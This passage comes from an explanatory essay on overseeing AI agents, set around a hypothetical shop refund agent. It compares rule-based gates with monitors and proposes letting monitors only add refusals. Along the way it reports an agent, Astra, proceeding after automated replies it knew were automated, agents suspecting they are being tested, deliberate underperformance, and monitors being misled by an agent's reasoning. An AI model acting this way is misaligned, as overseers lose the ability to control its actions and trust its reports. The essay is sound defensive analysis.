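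The shop could add a rule against using tokens that the agent finds by itself, but that rule would also block some legitimate repairs. It would not cover the next unexpected shortcut either, because people can only write rules for situations they have imagined, and an agent with a shell has far more options than anyone can list.

Two sessions can also contain the same actions and differ only in what the agent knew. In simulated cybersecurity tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often asked for permission before going further. It sometimes continued after receiving only automated replies, and in some of those cases its chain of thought showed that it knew they were automated. Someone who read only the log of actions would see a request, a reply and an action, and could conclude that a person had agreed. Astra often suspected that these tasks were simulations, so it might act differently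 in real work.

An agent can also do badly on a task deliberately, and the result alone may not show whether it held back or lacked the ability. OpenAI gives this as a main reason to want more than a record of actions. A gate would not help, because an agent that does a permitted task badly breaks no rule.

Small errors can also grow as they pass from one step to the next. Bhattarai and Vu describe how a speculation in a document can become a fact in a summary and then the basis for a recommendation. At the shop, one agent might note that a parcel was "possibly damaged", a second might shorten this to "damaged", and a third might pay the refund. If each step is independently correct 94.3% of the time, all ten steps in a chain are correct with probability 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56. A rule that accepts facts only from tool results would stop the third agent from relying on the note, but only if some tool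 can establish whether the parcel was damaged.

These arguments show that gates miss some harm, but not that monitors will catch it. In the misread cushion example, a monitor with the order record can spot the mistake if the agent writes "the cushion cost 180 dollars". If the agent writes nothing, or writes only that the customer deserves a refund, the monitor has almost no more evidence of the mistake than the gate has.

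### Combining a monitor with a gate

A developer who uses both has to decide which one can overrule the other. The safest arrangement lets the monitor add refusals but never grant permissions:

the action runs ⇔ σ(a, params, ctx) = allow, and the monitor does not object.

The second condition can only block actions that the gate would otherwise have run. Theorem 4.1 therefore still holds, even if the agent's reasoning completely misleads the monitor. The monitor's mistakes can block valid refunds or let through bad ones under 200 dollars, but they can't raise the cap. Codex's Auto-review has more power than this monitor because its approval lifts the sandbox's limits.

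The monitor must also finish before the shop sends the payment. The shop could pay small refunds immediately and hold larger ones for an hour, giving the monitor time to compare the agent's reasoning with the order and refer anything doubtful to a person. Customers would wait longer for larger refunds, and the shop would still need to know how often the monitor wrongly flags a refund.
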